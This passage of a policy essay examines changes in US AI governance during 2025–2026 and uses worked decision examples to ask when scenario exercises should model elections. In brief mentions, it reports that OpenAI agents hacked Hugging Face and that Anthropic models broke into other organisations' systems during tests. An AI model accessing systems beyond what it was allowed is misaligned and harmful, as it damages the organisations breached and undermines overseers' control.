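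- On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* records that the plan would create no new regulator.
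- On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws.

None of these steps is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, but they may still have had some effect. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. But Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a change the state would have made anyway.

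### What the same president changed in 2026

Sixteen months after cancelling Biden's reporting rules, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers volunteer powerful models for government examination before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated June 2, the National Security Agency decides which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to make them "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars its use to create a licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing.

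Trump planned to sign a draft of the order on May 21, two weeks before he signed the final version, but withdrew it within hours of the planned ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the main difference between the two versions was the government's access period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Some companies had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, thinks Sacks won the delay but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed "practically the same document". This dispute between people on the same side shortened the government's testing time by up to 60 days per model.

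The June order cites the "new national security considerations" that advanced capabilities raise. The summer's accidents can't have caused the order, because they came after it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal safeguards, external audits and board oversight, but the accord created no regulator. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the text. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive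 order and industry accord*).

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its members met the companies on December 3 to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. The companies will also monitor whether their models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

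The breaches therefore seem to explain why the administration acted and what it asked the companies to monitor, but they don't explain why it chose a voluntary accord. Another government could have responded to the same breaches with a law, and the choice fits Trump and Vance's existing views on regulation. This gives some support to the argument that AI forces governments to respond, but much less to the idea that they will all respond in the same way.

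The accord also has a Democratic precedent. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both documents. Biden's officials also held the first formal US talks with China about AI, in Geneva in May 2024. On September 25, 2026, after Trump had met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Both presidents used voluntary promises and talks with Beijing, and they differed most over whether companies should have legal duties.

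### The midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, against 173 for the Republicans, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. Control of AI legislation therefore changed hands largely because of events unrelated to AI, and a scenario model in which AI shapes politics would have missed these causes.

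The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the effects on policy are still small. The clearest is a change to a bill. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft federal AI law that would have suspended some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

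Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a new outline. Under her "floor preemption", states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that she might proceed without Obernolte, and that the new version would require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. The subject and the lead Democrat were the same as in July, but her party had since gained a majority. The timing is hard to explain without the election, although she has not released the full text and Congress may never pass it.

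Trump has promised to veto bills from a Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, the Democrats would need 31 House Republicans (fewer if they win the last undeclared seats) and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need four Republican senators.

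On their own, Democrats can open investigations, block presidential nominees and bargain over spending, as Franzen notes, but the election doesn't by itself reverse any executive policy. Their leaders have promised inquiries into AI companies and chip exports. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and those gains could affect AI policy sooner because states already write AI laws.

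### Divisions inside the parties

Those Republicans' votes could be won, because the party is divided over AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature and a former Google sales manager, wrote a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee with no votes against. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

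Republican voters evidently didn't reject him for opposing the White House on AI, though the result of one state primary depends on many other things. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. At a debate reported in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he argued against the three-year suspension of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

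Republicans also disagree about the companies. In November 2026, Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned. Meanwhile, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for chip exports to China, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, backed tighter export rules in the annual defence bill. Politicians who dislike regulation may still act against companies. Trump's Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and an appeals panel upheld that decision in September.

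Democrats are also divided. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the weaker replacement for his state's AI law. In the same month, the technology industry was urging Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad new AI bill, which he signed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wants a national ban on new data centres, while many local Democrats want the jobs and tax revenue. In Congress, some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. An exercise that labelled one future "Democratic" would leave out these disagreements.

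Data centres are the AI issue that divides people least along party lines. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them in November, according to The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy*. Restrictions won in the great majority of cases. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* counts 21 successful restrictions in Ohio, a state that Trump has carried three times. The institute opposes a national ban on data centres but thinks local communities should be free to reject them. *The News International* reports that voters rejected all but one measure, which is compatible with Cato's account only if it means that they rejected the data centres.

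Polls on how much AI mattered give answers that look contradictory:

| What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in the vote for Congress, *New York Times*/Siena, October | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Ranking of 11 issues, Gallup | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor, exit polls | 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi |
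| Whether AI will hurt society, exit polls | 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas, 55% in Mississippi |

The first two questions have voters weigh AI against prices and jobs, and the third doesn't. A voter can worry about a nearby data centre and still vote on the cost of groceries. People who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats in the same races, but supporters of both parties worry about the technology. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Mississippi's figures are also close to those of Ohio and Texas, though it is much more reliably Republican.

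### Sorting the causes

A change in AI policy probably results from a change of government if the new party promised it beforehand, made it soon after taking power, and had no new facts about AI to react to. It probably results from AI events if the same leaders changed course and their new policy addresses what had just happened. It most likely results from a factional dispute if allies fought over the decision and the outcome shifted as different people gained influence with the president.

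| Date | Change | Best explanation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump cancels Order 14110 | Turnover | Few |
| May 2025 | Commerce withdraws the diffusion rule | Turnover | Chipmakers and some allied countries had objected under Biden |
| June 2025 | The safety institute becomes CAISI | Turnover | A wider move from "safety" to "security", as in Britain |
| April–December 2025 | Chip sales to China stop, restart and widen | Factional dispute | Turnover, trade talks with Beijing |
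| December 2025 | Order 14365 challenges state laws | Turnover | Industry pressure after defeat in the Senate |
| June 2026 | Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing | AI events | Factional dispute over its timing and length |
| September 2026 | White House accord, dialogue with China | AI events | The coming midterms, industry's wish to avoid a law |
| November 2026 | Trahan rewrites her bill | Turnover in Congress | The summer's breaches |
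| November 2026 | Commerce restricts overseas chip rental | Unclear | The Nvidia scandal, the midterms, earlier plans |

Only the first row is close to certain. The others mix causes, and often one cause explains why a government acted while another explains what it did. The table also overrepresents turnover and disputes because it lists things that changed. It omits policies that both presidents left alone, such as testing for biological risks, which get little press coverage.

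A single change of president is not enough to separate the effect of a Republican from the effect of Donald Trump. Another Republican might have cancelled Biden's order and still refused to allow H200 sales to China. One case also can't establish how often reversals happen. Suppose someone starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for how often a new governing party reverses its predecessor's main AI policy. After one reversal in one handover, they should put the chance of a reversal at the next handover at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three. Including Britain, where Labour kept the Conservatives' institute and by autumn 2026 had not passed the binding rules it promised in its manifesto, lowers the estimate to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one in two.

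The legal instrument probably matters as much as the party. Biden made his reporting rules by executive order, and they lasted less than fifteen months. If Congress had passed them as a statute, Trump would have needed a majority in the House and probably 60 votes in the Senate to repeal them. The same Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping the states from regulating AI. The next president could cancel Trump's own AI orders in January 2029 as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

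### Which exercises pointed to 2025

Of the seven exercises compared earlier, only GO-Science's first set existed before January 2025, and its full version came out three months after Trump cancelled the order. A fairer question is therefore what each design would have prompted a reader to prepare for in autumn 2024.

GO-Science's first set would have alerted readers that countries might regulate AI differently. Its example of the Paris climate agreement suggested more, but gave readers no reason to expect a country to undo its own AI rules. CFG's working list would have given the best warning to anyone with access to it, because it still included the 2024 election.

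Of the published scenarios, Barnett's "Light-Touch" future comes closest to what happened. It would have led a reader to ask how to manage with little federal regulation, which is roughly what followed, but it doesn't describe a government dismantling existing rules to get there, and it gives no date. The RAND scenario about a coalition of democracies depends on chip controls, and Sullivan and Feldman's grid has an axis for how easily rivals catch up. Either might have led a careful reader to ask what would happen if Washington loosened the controls, but neither gives an election as a reason it might. *AI 2027* begins after the handover, and GO-Science's second set of scenarios describes the American shift only in hindsight.

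In the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, most forecasters rated the two candidates about equally likely to win, and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone who combined those two facts could have given the order's reporting rules roughly even odds of lasting through the winter.

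## When leaving politics out changes the decision

Whether a scenario exercise can leave politics out depends on the choice it is meant to inform. Even odds on an election, for example, are useful only to someone whose plans depend on who wins. An omitted variable matters to a choice only if some plausible value of it would reverse the ranking of the options. A variable can have a huge effect on outcomes without changing that ranking if it helps or harms every option equally.

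*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with Switzerland's search for a place to bury nuclear waste. Geologists compared three sites, partly by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors may change that chance a lot without changing which site is best. Others affect it less but are more likely to change the choice of site, so they deserve more of the geologists' time.

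### An institute or an audit law

Suppose a government wants a check on powerful AI models but has the money and staff for only one of two options. It can set up a safety institute by executive order, or it can ask the legislature for a law requiring developers to undergo independent audits. Suppose also that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The table gives invented values for each option.

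| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, supportive government | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Institute, hostile government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit law, either government | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The institute is worth more than the audit law while it has political support, but a hostile president can close it with a signature. Repealing the law would take votes that the president may not have.

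If planners assume a supportive government and vary only the speed of AI progress, the institute scores higher than the audit law in both futures, with an average of 8 against 4.5, so they will probably call it robust. But if the chance of a supportive government is only 0.5, the institute's average falls to 4 and the audit law scores higher. The institute has the higher average only when the chance of support is above 0.5625 (4.5 ÷ 8).

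In this example, the planners dropped the variable that reversed their ranking and kept one, the speed of progress, that made no difference to it. Speed matters only if they allow for some doubt about the government. At p = 0.6, the institute is better if progress is fast (6 to 5), and the audit law is better if it is slow (4 to 3.6).

The zeros in the table may be too pessimistic. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the US AI Safety Institute survived the 2025 handover and is now on its third name. If the institute kept a value of just over 1 under a hostile government, it would be the better choice at even odds. The election would still belong in the exercise, because the audit law would be better under a hostile government, but the planners would choose the institute anyway, knowing the risk.

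Suppose a foundation is choosing between two AI safety research programmes, worth 6 and 5 units on average under a supportive government. A hostile government would reduce these values by 2 units each, to 4 and 3. The election changes the result by twice as much as the foundation's choice does, but the first programme is better under either government. The foundation can therefore leave the election out of this comparison, though it might still need to consider it for other decisions, such as how much money to keep in reserve.

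The same rule applies to both examples. Let d be one option's lead over its rival under a supportive government, and let L be how much more value it loses than its rival under a hostile one. A hostile government reverses the ranking if L > d. If the probability of a hostile government is 1 − p, the rival is better on average when (1 − p)L > d. For the institute, d is 3.5 and L is 8. For the better research programme, d is 1 and L is 0, so the order stays the same however likely a hostile government is.

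### Assuming a government or averaging over several

Planners who don't want a political axis can either fix the government at today's value or average over the possible governments. Fixing it can produce errors in both directions. Someone planning under a hostile government would dismiss the institute as worthless, but if there is a 70% chance that the next government will be supportive, the institute will be worth 5.6 on average after the handover, more than the audit law.

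Averaging ranks the options correctly if the planners care only about expected value. At even odds, they can replace the institute's scores of 10 and 6 with 5 and 3, and compare these with the audit law's 5 and 4. This accounts for politics without adding scenarios, which answers much of the worry about having too many. The planners have to average the results under each government rather than imagine a government halfway between the parties, which may behave like neither.

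An average can hide risk. Suppose a country needs a check worth at least 3 to have a reasonable chance of catching a dangerous model. The audit law always meets that requirement. Half the time, the country would have no institute, even though the institute's averages of 5 and 3 both seem sufficient.

An average also hides the value of being able to change plans once the election result is known. If planners could learn who would govern before choosing, they would take the institute under a supportive government, for 8, and the audit law under a hostile one, for 4.5. That averages 6.25, compared with 4.5 for the best choice made without knowing. The difference, 1.75, is the value of knowing the election result in advance. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) describes the equivalent figure for perfect information as the most a decision-maker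 would pay for it. Learning the speed of AI progress would be worth nothing here at even odds, because the audit law is at least as good in both cases.

Waiting for the election would not gain the 1.75, though, because the hostile party would be very unlikely to pass the audit law if it won. Waiting would therefore be worth only 4. The planners should instead get the law passed before the election and switch to the institute if the supportive party wins. If switching reduces the value by 1 unit, this plan is worth 0.5 × (8 − 1) + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.75, which is more than either option alone. An exercise that used only averages would probably miss this plan, because its participants never learn the election result and respond to it.

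### Are elections too unpredictable?

A defender of the usual exercises might say that elections are too unpredictable to model, and there is some evidence for this. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how long a good forecaster would need to prove their skill. A forecaster who picks the right president three times out of four would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need 559 elections. These are best-case figures because they assume that a forecaster's skill never changes.

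State results don't help much, because forecasters tend to make the same mistake in many states at once. For example, a provisional count in Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* found that the final polling averages for the 2026 midterms underestimated the Democrats in all 12 contested Senate races, by an average of 4.75 points. Grimmer and his co-authors also argue that forecasters' stated margins of error are much too narrow.

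But whether elections are predictable is a separate question from how well anyone can judge forecasters. Control of the House in 2026 was fairly predictable months ahead. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that from late May to election day, his own model and two prediction markets gave the Democrats average chances of 84–89% in the House and 51–57% in the Senate. Morris was grading himself against his competitors, so his ranking deserves some suspicion, but the market odds were public at the time.

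The size of the victory was harder to foresee. Democrats won more than a dozen House seats in which none of ten forecasts had them ahead (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*). On the afternoon of the vote, the two main prediction markets still gave the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race a 70% chance of winning (Reuters, 2026, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*). The same markets were also wrong about Wisconsin's Democratic primary in August (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

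How much accuracy a planner needs depends on the decision. On the eve of the midterms, forecasts of a Democratic House ranged from 84% to 98%. If the safety institute had needed a Democratic House, it would have been the better choice under every forecast, since all were well above the break-even point of 56.25%. Forecasts of a Democratic Senate ranged from about 50% to 82%, so if the institute had needed a Democratic Senate, some forecasters would have preferred the audit law and others the institute. Choosing the institute at a true probability of 50% would lose only half a unit on average, while choosing the audit law at 82% would lose about two.

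For an election several years away, a planner may have nothing better than even odds, but those odds are still usable. As *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains, the average of a sound forecast's possible future values should equal its value today. A planner who must decide now can therefore use today's odds without expecting later ones to be higher or lower.

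Engineers account for floods even though they can't predict them. In the example that Straub and his co-authors use to explain their method, nobody can know the greatest load a protection system will face, so they compare systems by their average loss over all possible loads. A planner can treat an election the same way, comparing plans by their average loss over the possible results.

Planners usually make a variable an axis because it is unpredictable. If unpredictability were a reason to exclude variables, they would also have to drop alignment difficulty and the speed of AI progress. Technology forecasts can be hard to score even afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The prediction could have come true in quite different decades,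 depending on how many people "wide" means. A US presidential election, by contrast, has a known date, usually two plausible winners, and a result that everybody can check.

The danger is treating a rough probability as exact. One forecaster gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016 and later wrote in a Center for Politics article that marketing such forecasts to the public is "at best a disservice". An exercise that relied on that figure would have been little better than one that assumed Clinton would win. The planner should check whether the choice stays the same across a wide range of probabilities, perhaps from 35% to 65% for a distant election, and look for a more cautious plan if the choice changes.

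### What a party label predicts

Adding parties to an exercise can create another kind of false precision, because a scenario called "Democratic government" might describe very different policies. The Democrats elected in November 2026 include moderates from states that Trump had carried and at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

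Their ideas about AI vary as much. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, a new Democratic senator, wants an independent technical agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. Among Republicans, Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", while Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for more of the harm their systems cause.

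Even people who know the election result disagree about what it means for AI policy. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that a strong AI law would pass in the first few months of 2027. He suspected it would require testing and approval for the most powerful models. He thought Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that Trump himself might sign something "unthinkable a year ago". National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts more hearings and investigations, but warns that vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats may keep many bills from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle. Anyone designing an exercise with "Democrats win Congress" as an axis would have to choose between these predictions or split the scenario again.

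Under the ranking test, the label is worth having if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose one party would keep the institute with a probability of 80% and the other with a probability of 30%. The institute is then worth 6.4 under the first party and 2.4 under the second, compared with 4.5 for the audit law, so the label helps the planner choose even though it is often wrong. If the probabilities were 70% and 60%, the institute would be worth 5.6 or 4.8, which is more than the audit law in both cases, and the planner could drop the label.

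In most exercises it would be safer to name scenarios after government actions, such as "the president cancels the order", and to use the parties only to estimate how likely those actions are. Naming them this way also makes planners consider which office matters. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the midterms left Trump's executive actions on AI in force. A new president can therefore immediately threaten an institute that depends on an executive order, while a new Congress can threaten it more slowly, through its funding.

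### Research priorities

Leaving out elections is easiest to defend when choosing between kinds of technical research. A less friendly government would probably make most safety research programmes harder to apply by similar amounts, so their ranking would stay the same.

Some research is useful only if a government acts on it, such as work on instruments for inspecting another country's data centres. Other research needs government help, such as access to classified information about weapons. Either kind could be the best use of money under one government and nearly worthless under another. Even for these projects, the planner may not need to consider political parties, because Ryan Greenblatt's levels of political will may be enough to tell the projects apart.

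An exercise about how fast AI companies will expand could probably leave out the 2026 midterms. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expect AI capital spending to stay robust in 2027 despite the Democratic gains. A company deciding where to build has more reason to include the midterms, because they could change which state it chooses. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity, and he expects new Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction.

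### Domestic regulation

Politics is hardest to leave out when the options are domestic rules that differ in how easily a new government can cancel them. The institute and the audit law are an example, but the comparison so far has overstated the law's value by treating its passage as certain. If the chance of passage is q, the law is worth 4.5q. At even odds of a supportive government, the law beats the institute only if 4.5q > 4, which means its chance of passing must be above about 89%.

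Few bills have odds that good, particularly while Trump is promising vetoes. He also said that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A planner who considers that statutes last longer, but not that they are harder to pass, is still leaving out part of the politics.

Trying for the law first may still be the better plan. If the government can still set up the institute after the bill fails, the attempt is worth 4.5q + 4(1 − q), which is never less than the institute's 4. But the attempt takes effort and can gain at most half a unit. If AI is moving fast enough that a year's delay matters, the government should probably start with the institute.

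Some regulatory choices depend less on politics. According to National Law Review, children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chances of passing because both parties support them. Officials comparing two technical standards for chip tracking, for instance, could reasonably ignore the next election if both parties would enforce either standard. They would need to consider it if one standard required an agency that only one party wanted to fund.

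### Agreements between countries

A hotline for reporting AI accidents costs little and could be useful within months, so it is worth having under almost any future president. Planners can leave elections out of that decision. Elections matter more for a treaty that has to last ten years, because its value depends on governments that nobody has elected yet.

Suppose the United States could sign a demanding treaty worth 3 units a year or a modest one worth 2, starting in 2029. Every later president would keep the modest treaty, so it is worth 20 over ten years. The demanding treaty might end when a new presidential term begins after the 2032 and 2036 elections, and its chance of surviving each time is r. Its expected value is 12 for the first four years, 12r for the next four and 6r² for the last two. An exercise that assumed today's policy would last would value the demanding treaty at 30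 and favor it over the modest one. With the elections included, the demanding treaty has the higher expected value only if r is above about 0.53.

A co-author of *AI 2040* was less pessimistic, giving an international slowdown a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years. If all that risk came from the two elections, r would be about 0.71, and the demanding treaty would be worth about 23.5. A sizeable risk of withdrawal does not by itself make the modest treaty better.

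The ranking can still change if a collapse leaves the world worse off than if nobody had signed. Countries might, for example, rush to use chips they had stockpiled under the treaty. With a 50% chance of collapse, the demanding treaty loses its lead once the damage exceeds about 7 units. Plan A in *AI 2040* would put new data centres abroad partly to limit this kind of damage. Whether that is enough depends partly on how a president leaves the treaty. Giving a year's notice and keeping the inspectors in place would do much less harm than leaving overnight to win a race.
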